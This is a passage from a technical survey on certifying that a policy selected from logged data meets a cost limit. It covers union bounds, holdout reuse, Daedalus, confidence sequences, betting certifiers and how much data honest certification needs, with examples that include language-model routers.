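The selective bound depends on how close the runner-up came, not on the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and a runner-up at 0.500, the winner passes a limit of 0.50 under selective inference but fails under a union bound, which gives 0.512. However, a search over 100 policies usually produces a close runner-up, and the selective bound is useless after a near tie. With two candidates and a runner-up at 0.480, the winner passes under the union bound, which gives 0.493, but fails under selective inference.

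The method's error rate holds separately for each candidate that might win, which is more than a certificate needs. The method also relies on assumptions that logged data often don't satisfy. *SNPL* notes that the selective inference literature depends on parametric assumptions, such as normal errors. In the example with a runner-up at 0.480, the bound comes from the ratio of two tail probabilities, 0.0012 and 0.024. A normal approximation can be badly wrong that far into the tail when a few episodes have very large weights.

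The user must also be able to write down exactly which logs would have led to the same choice. This is easy if the rule is to pick the policy with the lowest of ten averages. Nobody can do it for an optimizer like CMA-ES, which takes thousands of random steps, or for an analyst who dropped some policies after seeing a chart.

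## Using the same test data more than once

Suppose a candidate fails the safety test and the team wants to test another one on the same test data. It can do this safely if it plans for up to K tests, uses an error level of δ/K in each, sees only whether a candidate passed or failed, and stops at the first pass:

1. Treat the selection data as known. The first candidate is then one definite policy.
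2. The team looks for a second candidate only if the first one failed. The failure is all it has learned from the test data, so the second candidate is also a definite policy.
3. The same holds for every later candidate. The selection data therefore fix the whole sequence of K policies, even if nobody has written it down.
4. By the union bound, the probability that any candidate over the limit passes is at most K · δ/K = δ.

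Each candidate must meet the same requirement it would if the team had submitted all K together. Testing one at a time saves the team from finding candidates it turns out not to need, but the team cannot choose among several that pass.

### What changes when the team sees the bound

The proof fails if the team sees the numerical bound or the estimated cost, because the next candidate can then depend on that number. In the clinic example, every treatment fails for 60% of patients. Suppose the team sorts the patients by postcode into 200 groups, with about 20 test patients in each. It then submits 200 policies, one for each group, that always give treatment A to that group and assign everyone else a treatment at random.

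All 200 policies have estimated costs close to 0.60 and fail. But the team can combine them into a policy that gives treatment A in every group where the estimate was below average. By a rough calculation, this policy's estimated cost on the same test data is 0.39, with an upper t bound of 0.43. Even at an error level of δ/201, the bound is only about 0.47, so the policy passes even though its true cost is 0.60. If the team had seen only "fail" for each of the 200 policies, it would have learned nothing about the groups.

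Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a counting argument that covers both cases. If k bits are enough to describe everything the analyst has learned from the data so far, there are at most 2ᵏ possible next steps. If each would go wrong with probability at most β on fresh data, then by the union bound the probability that the chosen step goes wrong is at most 2ᵏ · β. The argument holds for any data distribution. A team can apply it by counting every candidate it might test, under any sequence of results, and dividing δ by the total.

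In the running example, with a limit of 0.50, the totals for up to ten tests on 4,000 episodes are:

| What the team sees | Possible candidates | Highest average that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 10 | 0.459 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the second pass | 55 | 0.451 |
| Pass or fail, always running all ten tests | 1,023 | 0.438 |
| The bound to three decimal places | about 10²⁷ | about 0.32 |

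(The last row assumes 1,000 possible values for each bound. It is only a rough guide, because the normal approximation is unreliable so far into the tail.)

Dwork and colleagues base their SparseValidate method on this argument. The analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout (test) set. If nearly all the answers are the same, the full list of answers has a short description, so the analyst can ask many questions. The quantity behind a question need not be bounded, so the method suits a safety test on weighted costs with a long tail.

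### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Thresholdout, from the same paper, lets the analyst ask for averages. The analyst submits a function with values between 0 and 1, and the program compares its average on the training data with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that. If they are far apart, the program returns the holdout average with random noise added. (The paper's introduction has the training average here, which must be a slip, because the analyst can already compute that.)

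The guarantee comes from differential privacy, as with ε-stability, and it requires independent episodes from a single distribution. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n². These are only growth rates, so a team with 4,000 test episodes can't use them to work out how many policies it can check.

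Thresholdout is also poorly suited to weighted costs because it takes values between 0 and 1. If the costs can be as large as 10, the team must divide them by 10 first, and an error of 0.02 in the answer becomes an error of 0.2 in the cost. Thresholdout's answers are accurate only to within a tolerance, so a certificate would have to add that tolerance to its margin.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine learning competitions, limits feedback by showing a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by at least a fixed step. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. With costs between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.05, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, however many policies people submit.

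The Ladder is designed to keep the best displayed score accurate, but turning that score into a certificate requires a wider margin than certifying policies fixed in advance. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 test episodes, the Hoeffding margin that accounts for all the possible candidates is about 0.11·R, where R is the largest possible weighted cost, compared with 0.035·R for 1,000 policies fixed in advance.

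### Daedalus and Daedalus2

Thomas and colleagues also consider a system that puts each certified policy to work and keeps learning. Their algorithm Daedalus starts with a list that contains only the initial policy, and then repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy on the list with the highest estimated return for a set number of episodes.
2. Add one fifth of the new episodes to the selection data and the rest to the test data.
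3. Search the selection data for a candidate and give it the safety test.
4. If the candidate passes and has a higher estimated return than every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test data.

Daedalus keeps the test data when a candidate fails. This is harmless because the failure doesn't affect which policy runs next or what the next search can find. An accepted candidate affects both, so Daedalus discards the test episodes that led to its acceptance.

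Each round has an error probability of at most δ. The paper bounds the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds by min{1, 2δ}. This is correct for two rounds, but it must be a misprint for min{1, kδ}, the union bound. For ten independent tests at δ = 0.05, the error rate can reach 40%, while 2δ allows only 10%.

Daedalus2 never discards its test data, so old test episodes can influence a later candidate that they also help to test. The first candidate's test result determines which policy runs next, and that policy generates the new selection data for the second candidate. Daedalus2 also uses the test data when it estimates which policy on the list has the highest return.

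Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted returns may therefore be biased, and that their theory covers only Daedalus. They still recommend Daedalus2, because they expect the bias to be small and the growing test set to help a lot. With the concentration inequality, they expect the bound to be so conservative that the error from reusing data is small by comparison. Daedalus2 with that inequality also keeps its per-round guarantee until the policy first changes, because every episode before then comes from the initial policy.

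In experiments with Daedalus2 at δ = 0.05, the share of policies wrongly declared safe was zero in a gridworld and in a simulation of online advertising based on real data. In Mountain Car, it was below 0.6% for every bound and search method tested.

These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the reuse is valid. The advertising curves average only ten trials, and zero errors in ten trials is compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The limit was the initial policy's performance. In Mountain Car the algorithm soon far exceeded it, so few later candidates there can have been close to it. A proof would have to cover environments where most candidates are slightly worse than the limit, and these experiments barely test that case.

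The 0.6% error rate for Mountain Car may also be a share of individual safety tests rather than of runs. The curves cover 100 runs of 900 episodes each, with one test per batch of 50 episodes, which makes 18 tests per run and 1,800 in total. An error rate of 0.6% would then mean about 11 errors, which could affect up to 11% of the runs.

With 200 episodes, Daedalus2 reached an average return between 0.70 and 0.86 in Mountain Car, compared with about 0.6 for the batch algorithm. Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to collecting data with better and better policies. Daedalus also collects data this way, so the comparison doesn't show how much Daedalus2 gains by keeping old test data.

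A cautious user could make the reuse valid by correcting for every candidate the algorithm might test. If the algorithm runs for at most 18 rounds and stops after accepting four policies, the candidates it tests depend on which rounds end in acceptance, which gives about 4,000 possible candidates in total. Testing each at δ/4,000 roughly doubles Hoeffding's margin. This correction is valid only if the choice of which policy to run next depends solely on the selection data and the pass-or-fail results, so the user would have to drop Daedalus2's use of test returns in that choice.

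### Looking again as the logs grow

Even with a single policy, testing again after each new batch of episodes raises the error rate. Suppose the policy's true cost is exactly at the limit, the batches are equal in size, averages are roughly normal, and each test uses all the data so far at the 5% level. The probability that the policy has passed at least once is about 8% after two tests, 13% after five and 17% after ten, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

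Using new data for each test makes the results independent, which increases the chance of at least one wrong pass. Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021) propose such a scheme in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*. In each round, a learning program receives 300 new episodes from an existing controller, trains on 20 of them and uses the other 280 to compute a bootstrap lower bound on the new policy's return. The program stops when the bound exceeds the controller's estimated return. In the experiments on Mountain Car, it always stopped within ten rounds.

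Radi and colleagues use new samples for each test "to avoid the multiple comparisons problem". This prevents the policy from overfitting to old test data, but it doesn't correct for the policy having ten chances to pass, each at δ = 0.05. If the policy stayed just below the controller's level and each test had an error rate of exactly 5%, the policy would wrongly pass at least one test in about 40% of runs.

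This danger depends on how the policy learns. Behavior cloning, one of the three learning methods in the experiments, imitates the controller and at best matched it. A policy like that can stay close to the limit for many rounds. Double DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, beat the controller, and two of the three estimators detected this by the fourth round. The plots average over 40 runs, so they can't show how often a single run would have passed a policy worse than the controller.

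The bounds are also only approximate, because Radi and colleagues use the bootstrap and estimate the controller's action probabilities from the test data.

### Spending δ over many rounds

A team can repair such a scheme by dividing δ among the rounds. With a maximum of ten rounds, it can use δ/10 in each. Without a maximum, it needs a sequence of levels that adds up to no more than δ, such as δ/2ᵏ in round k:

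δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + ... = δ

Another such sequence is δ/(k(k + 1)), which shrinks more slowly. With 4,000 new test episodes in each round, the highest averages that pass are:

| Round | δ/2ᵏ | δ/(k(k + 1)) | δ/20, for at most 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.456 |
| 5 | 0.453 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| 10 | 0.438 | 0.448 | 0.456 |
| 20 | 0.416 | 0.442 | 0.456 |

Halving δ each round works well if the team expects to succeed within a few rounds, but it makes the tests in later rounds very strict. A team that expects a long project should choose a sequence that decreases more slowly. In either case, the team has to choose the sequence before the first test.

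*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) uses the halving sequence to train an orchestrator, a program that decides which language model to call next and which earlier outputs that model may read. In each round, the algorithm trains several candidates with different step sizes, collects new validation episodes under the current orchestrator, and computes a lower bound on each candidate's improvement. All the bounds in round k hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ/2ᵏ. The algorithm adopts the candidate with the highest bound if that bound is positive, and otherwise stops.

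The algorithm stops at the first round without a certified improvement. If each round had only one candidate, the algorithm might not need to divide δ among the rounds, because the first harmful candidate would either pass, with probability at most δ, or end the run. With several candidates per round, a harmful one can fail while a good one passes, and the run then continues to another round in which a harmful candidate could pass. The algorithm therefore has to divide δ for its guarantee to cover all rounds.

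In 6,000 validation runs on small problems where the researchers could calculate the true gains, the algorithm never accepted a harmful candidate. The main experiments, with language models on five benchmarks, used only one round at δ = 0.05, with 8,000 validation episodes, so they don't show how well dividing δ works over a long series of updates.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A *confidence sequence* lets a team look after every episode. It gives an upper bound Uₙ for each sample size n, such that

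Pr(Uₙ is below the expected cost for at least one n) ≤ δ

With a confidence sequence, the team can stop whenever the bound reaches the limit or continue for as long as it likes, but the margin is wider than for a single test. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, a standard confidence sequence tuned for about 5,000 episodes has a margin of roughly 0.039 at that sample size, compared with 0.023 for a single test. A union bound over 18 looks would give about the same margin as the confidence sequence.

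One way to build such a procedure is to treat certification as a betting game. The certifier starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new episode that the policy meets the cost limit L. For costs between 0 and 1, its wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth · [1 + λ · (w·(1 − C) − (1 − L))]

Here w and C are the episode's importance weight and cost. The stake λ may depend on earlier episodes but not on the current one. It lies between 0 and 1/(1 − L), which keeps wealth from becoming negative. With L = 0.50 and λ = 0.1, an episode with a weight of 2 and a cost of 0.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.07, and an episode with a weight of 0 multiplies it by 0.95.

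If the policy is over the limit, w·(1 − C) averages less than 1 − L, so every bet loses on average. By Ville's inequality, nonnegative wealth that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the certifier can therefore pass the policy as soon as the wealth reaches 20, however often anyone has checked the wealth before then. The weights need no upper limit, because a large weight can only increase the wealth.

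In *The Certification Exponent*, Wang (2026) asks how many logged episodes a certifier needs to show that a new policy is better than the behavior policy. Wang credits Karampatziakis and colleagues (2021) and Waudby-Smith and colleagues (2024) with betting confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits, and extends betting to episodes with several decisions, where both policies may use the whole history.

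The answer depends on a number K*, the certification exponent. Consider every environment in which the new policy is no better than the behavior policy. K* measures how closely the best-matching one could imitate the real logs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution of logged episodes. A small K* means that such an environment would produce very similar logs. Any certifier with error level δ needs at least

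ln(1/δ) / K*

episodes on average. If the improvement is small, K* is roughly the squared improvement divided by twice the variance of the best estimator. An improvement of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 1 therefore needs about 2,400 episodes on average at δ = 0.05.

A better estimator can't remove this limit. A certifier that stops in half the minimum average time will, in some environment, wrongly certify the policy with probability at least √δ, which is about 22% for δ = 0.05.

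Long episodes can make K* tiny. Suppose the behavior policy chooses between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy takes one particular action at each step. If the reward comes at the end and averages 0.6 under the new policy and 0.4 under the behavior policy, Wang's bound implies that any valid certifier needs nearly eight million episodes on average.

Wang's own certifier approaches the minimum as δ shrinks. It bets on the improvement, and it also bets on which actions the logs will show, at odds set by the behavior policy's known probabilities. These side bets earn nothing on average, but they can offset losses on the main bet, which allows larger stakes.

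In simulations, the certifier's median stopping time was between 1.13 and 1.64 times the theoretical minimum. This comparison slightly favors the certifier, because the minimum applies to the average stopping time, which is usually higher than the median. Older bounds, including the capped one from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, needed 9 to 52 times as many episodes or failed to certify. Wang applied them at sample sizes that doubled each time, with a union bound over the looks. Most of the problems were small enough to list every possible episode, and the method requires exact behavior probabilities, so the advantage could be smaller on real logs.

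For a pool of K candidates, Wang uses a union bound. Each candidate has its own certifier at level δ/K, all the certifiers use the same episodes, and the first candidate certified is chosen as the policy. At δ = 0.05, a candidate needs a wealth of 200 if there are ten candidates and 20,000 if there are 1,000. The minimum average number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the required wealth, so it is about 1.8 times as large for ten candidates as for one, and 3.3 times as large for 1,000.

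The pool has to be complete before the betting starts. If the team thinks of another candidate later, it can start a new certifier with a wealth of 1 and bet only on episodes that arrive afterwards. The team must have reserved part of δ for this beforehand, for instance by giving the kth candidate a level of δ/2ᵏ.

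## How much data honest certification costs

Any valid way to certify a policy found by a search needs more data than certifying one fixed in advance. The running example, with 5,000 episodes and a limit of 0.50, puts the methods on one scale. With the normal approximation, the margins are:

| Method | Test episodes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance | 5,000 | 0.0233 |
| Stable selection with γ = 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.0248 |
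| 20/80 split | 4,000 | 0.0260 |
| Union bound, 2 candidates | 5,000 | 0.0277 |
| 40/60 split | 3,000 | 0.0300 |
| 50/50 split | 2,500 | 0.0329 |
| Union bound, 5 candidates | 5,000 | 0.0329 |
| Union bound, 10 candidates | 5,000 | 0.0364 |
| Union bound, 100 candidates | 5,000 | 0.0465 |

The union-bound rows assume that somebody listed the candidates before seeing the logs. A 20/80 split gives a narrower margin than a correction for just two candidates, and a 50/50 split gives the same margin as a correction for five. A correction for 100 candidates gives the same margin as a split that leaves only a quarter of the data for the test.

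### What the margins leave out

A smaller test set widens the margin and makes the test average noisier. If we compare how often a good policy passes, a 50/50 split ties with a correction for about 13 candidates instead of five. This assumes the search found the good policy. A split may miss it, because it uses less data to choose and then commits to one candidate.

Suppose one candidate has a true cost of 0.45, all the estimates are independent, and the split submits the candidate with the lowest average in the selection data. These are the chances of certifying the good policy:

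| Method | 9 others barely over the limit | 99 others barely over the limit | 99 others at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/80 split | 50% | 19% | 92% |
| 50/50 split | 65% | 40% | 80% |
| Union bound on all data | 83% | 60% | 60% |

When the other candidates are nearly as good as the best one, the split often selects the wrong policy for certification, and the union bound does better despite its wider margin. When the others are much worse, 1,000 episodes are enough to find the good policy, so correcting for the other 99 candidates wastes data. CSPI-MT's advantage over CSPI was likewise largest where the selection data were unreliable for choosing a candidate.

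An interval's width can also mislead because it depends partly on how the interval is built. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared methods that widen an ordinary confidence interval with methods that build a new one for the same selected target. In one example, they added random noise to a set of normal estimates and picked the largest result as the winner. The stable-selection method, which widens the ordinary interval, gave a much wider interval than data fission, which builds a new one from the information that the noise hid from the selection. With 100 estimates whose true means were all equal, even the narrowest valid interval centered on the winner's estimate was wider on average than the data fission interval.

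Such an interval has to allow for the winner's curse in both directions, even though the bias goes only one way. A cost certificate uses only the interval's upper end, so some of the width that Perry and colleagues treat as a drawback of widening doesn't affect the certificate.

### From margins to sample sizes

To pass 80% of the time, a policy's true cost must be 0.84 standard errors below the highest average that passes. If its cost is a distance g below the limit, the number of test episodes needed is

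n = (z + 0.84)² · s² / g²

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted costs and z is the normal quantile for an error level of δ/K. For a true cost of 0.45 and a limit of 0.50, this gives:

| Candidates | Episodes needed | Relative to one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,470 | 1 |
| 2 | 3,140 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4,670 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 6,830 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 8,960 | 3.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,200 | 6.2 |

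Each tenfold increase in K adds roughly 2,100 episodes. The probability of a normal error larger than z standard errors shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), so dividing this probability by K adds about 2·ln K to z². The number of episodes needed, n, is roughly proportional to z², so it grows with the logarithm of K.

This calculation is optimistic if the weighted costs have a long tail, because a union bound relies on the normal approximation further out in its tail. With 5,000 episodes and a skewness of 10, Hesterberg's formula gives an error rate of about 0.14% for a nominal 0.05% test, nearly three times the nominal rate. With 100 candidates barely over the limit, the overall error rate could then reach about 14%.

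Adding rules to a catalog lowers the certified gain only slightly when the effect is large compared with the noise. *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) compares rules for setting a reserve price, the lowest bid that an auction accepts, on logs of 53 million auctions. The logs record the highest bid, which is enough to compute what each rule would have earned if bidders had not reacted. As the catalog grew from 3 rules to 19, the critical value rose from 2.394 to 3.008, and the lower bound on the best rule's revenue gain fell from 42.15% to 40.71%, while the estimated gain stayed at 47.66%. By the same formula, 1,000 rules would still give a lower bound of about 38%.

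Those bounds are probably too tight, because their standard errors come from only seven daily values. Using Student's t critical values, about 3.3 and 4.9, would put the lower bounds near 40% and 36%. The bounds also don't account for bidders changing their bids, which they have a reason to do because the winning rule uses the highest bid to determine whether to raise the price.

### How much data to use for selection

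The best split depends on how much a poor choice costs compared with a wide margin. The following model is only an illustration, not a published result. Let ρ be the share of the logs in the selection data. Suppose the chosen policy costs on average a/√ρ more than the best candidate, and the safety test's margin is b/√(1 − ρ). Both use up room below the cost limit, so the user wants to minimize

a/√ρ + b/√(1 − ρ)

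Setting the derivative to zero gives a/ρ^(3/2) = b/(1 − ρ)^(3/2), and therefore

ρ/(1 − ρ) = (a/b)^(2/3)

The best share of the data to use for selection is half when a and b are equal and 20% when a is an eighth of b.

With the normal approximation, b is 1.645 in units of s/√n. The value of a depends on the candidates. Suppose their estimates are independent and all but one have the same true cost. If the exception is far better than the rest, the search will find it, and if it is barely better, missing it costs little. The average loss is largest somewhere in between, and at that point the model gives:

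| Candidates | a, in units of s/√n | a/b | Best share for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 37% |
| 100 | 1.36 | 0.82 | 47% |

So for a large pool, the best share in the worst case is near one half, well above the 20–25% common in practice. The search is usually easier in real problems because candidates often resemble each other and the gap between them is rarely the most damaging size, which makes a smaller. With Hoeffding's inequality and weighted costs up to 10, b rises to about 12, and the best share for 100 candidates falls to 19%, close to the 20% that Thomas and colleagues used.

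The exact split doesn't matter much either. For 100 candidates, a 40% share brings the sum within 1% of its minimum, while a 20% share puts it 15% above the minimum. For two candidates, a 40% share puts it about 5% above. So 40/60 is a reasonable choice when the normal approximation is good enough and the user doesn't know how hard the search will be.

### A cost law for limits on a quantile

Bourigault and Bourigault derive a formula for how much data a related certificate needs. Their certificate limits a quantile of the cost instead of its mean, for instance by requiring that at least 95% of requests stay within a budget. Each request involves one decision, and the behavior policy's probabilities are known. Up to a constant factor, the number of logged requests needed is

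W(1 − p) · log(K/δ) / γ²

The symbols are:

- W, the largest possible importance weight;
- p, the share of requests that must stay within the budget, so that 1 − p is the share that may exceed it;
- K, the number of candidates, which the user fixes without looking at these logs;
- δ, the error level;
- γ, how far the safe policy's share of over-budget requests is below 1 − p.

For example, with W = 64, p = 0.90, K = 32, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the formula gives about 16,500 requests. In simulations, a betting test needed 3.1 to 3.8 times that many to certify the safe candidate 90% of the time, and an empirical Bernstein bound needed 4.7 to 5.4 times as many, so this example would take at least 50,000 requests. Halving γ would quadruple the number of requests, while raising K from 32 to 1,024 would increase it by only about half.

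A limit on a quantile doesn't cap how far a request can exceed the budget. If 1% of requests may exceed it, a policy can pass even when each of those requests costs a thousand times the budget, which puts the mean at over ten times the budget. But if every cost is either 0 or 1, the share of requests that cost 1 equals the expected cost, so the formula also applies to an ordinary cost certificate with a limit of 1 − p.

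The researchers tested their methods on RouterBench, which records the quality and dollar cost of five language models' answers to 36,481 prompts. The candidates were routers, policies that decide which model answers each prompt. In a stress test, every router was slightly over the limit, and the user selected and certified on the same data. Without a correction for the number of candidates, the betting test gave a false certificate in 26% of runs with 32 routers, 67% with 128 and 100% with 1,024. With valid corrections, the rate of false certificates never exceeded 0.8%.

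Splitting the logs in half was also valid, but it needed more logs than applying the same type of bound to all the data: 1.4 to 1.9 times as many in the synthetic problems and 6.6 to 11 times as many on RouterBench. The router chosen on the selection half was often just under the limit and then failed the test. A search that left a margin, like the inflated forecasts described earlier, might avoid much of the need for extra logs. In a similar experiment that limited the number of tokens language models generated, splitting needed only about 1.6 to 2.1 times as many logs.

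The union bound can also require more logs when the extra candidates add nothing. In a simulation with p = 0.90, the empirical Bernstein method needed 17,700 logs for five distinct routers. Listing each router 25 times raised this to 26,200, although the choice was the same.

The choice of which quantity to bound can affect the number of logs needed more than the correction does. Bounding w·(1 − C) from below avoids the problem of a long right tail, but it takes more logs when violations are rare, because the weighted share of requests within the budget then varies much more than the weighted share over it. On RouterBench, with p = 0.95 and the behavior policy choosing models uniformly, the empirical Bernstein method needed 26,700 logs to bound the within-budget share from below and 1,900 to bound the over-budget share from above. Bounding the over-budget share directly is therefore better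 when violations are rare and the weights have known, moderate limits.

### Costs that no method avoids

Bourigault and Bourigault also prove a lower bound for a family of problems in which each candidate always takes its own action, and the behavior policy takes each of those actions with probability 1/W. In one environment every candidate breaks the limit, and in each of K others exactly one candidate is safe. Only about one log in W shows the action that distinguishes a given safe environment from the unsafe one. Any procedure that has error level δ and certifies the safe candidate with probability at least 1 − β needs

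n ≥ W(1 − p) · H / (16γ²)

Here H is the larger of a confidence term and a search term. The confidence term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − β and one that lands heads with probability δ. The search term, (1 − β)·ln K − ln 2, reflects the information needed to identify one safe candidate among K.

With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the confidence term is about 2.4, and the term for searching among candidates exceeds it above about 30 candidates. For 1,000 candidates, H is about 5.5, so the minimum amount of data is 2.3 times as large as for a small pool. No multiple-comparisons correction can remove this growth with log K in problems of this kind, but the result doesn't cover lists of near-duplicate candidates.

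The bound is far too low to use as a sample-size estimate. In the example with 32 candidates, it requires only about 390 logs, while actual methods needed at least 50,000. A separate numerical calculation in the paper puts a ceiling on the power of any valid procedure, which gives a much better idea of how far methods could improve. The betting test needed 2.1 to 3.5 times as many logs as that ceiling implies.

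Splitting doesn't remove the need for data that grows with log K, because the search itself needs that data. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies choosing one of k actions from fixed logs, without a certificate. If the logs hold n outcomes for each action, then for every selection method there is some environment in which its choice is worse than the best action by at least a constant times √(ln k / n) on average. Picking the action with the highest average outcome comes close to this limit in the worst case, so a more elaborate search can't improve the worst case by much.

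Choosing a policy can also be as hard as estimating its value. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proves this by turning a selection method into an evaluation method. The user applies the selection method to the policy and an alternative whose value is known, raises or lowers the known value depending on which one is selected, and repeats. For values between 0 and 1, eight such comparisons locate the policy's value to within 0.01. So in the worst case, anything that makes evaluation require more data, such as long episodes, makes selection require more data too.

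Only the episodes on which two policies differ help tell them apart. In a lower bound for reserve prices, Shekhar and Howard therefore count only the auctions in which the highest bid falls between the two policies' thresholds. For the median pair of policies in their catalog, these auctions made up 0.046% of the logs, or about 25,000 of the 53 million.

### Weighing NSF against a false certificate

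The guarantee does not count NSF as an error, but returning NSF can mean losing the benefit of a good policy. With a 20/80 split of the 5,000 episodes, a candidate with a true cost of 0.45 ends in NSF 6% of the time at δ = 0.05, 20% at δ = 0.01 and 47% at δ = 0.001.

Suppose half of all candidates are like this one and the other half are barely over the limit. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 prevents four false certificates per 100 bad candidates but rejects about 14 more of every 100 good policies. This is worthwhile only if a false certificate does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as an unused good policy. Lowering δ further, from 0.01 to 0.001, is worthwhile only if a false certificate does about 30 times as much harm.

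The harm from a false certificate depends on how far the policy is over the limit and how soon somebody notices. A policy barely over the limit is the most likely to pass wrongly and usually does the least damage. An NSF may be only a delay if the team can collect more logs and has reserved part of δ for another test. In a medical setting where data arrive slowly, though, an NSF may leave patients on an inferior treatment for years.

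How much quality is lost when a method returns NSF also depends on the policy that stays in place. In one RouterBench experiment, Bourigault and Bourigault required 95% of requests to stay within the budget and used 3,640 logs. The betting test certified a router with a quality score of 0.606, close to the 0.614 of the best router that met the limit. Less efficient methods certified nothing and left the default in place. The default sent every prompt to the small model Mistral-7B and scored 0.305, about half the best quality attainable within the limit. Ignoring the limit would have raised quality to 0.779 but put about 91% of requests over the budget.

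In the experiment with token limits, the default answered 88.3% of new problems correctly and the certified router answered 90.2%, so an NSF lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.
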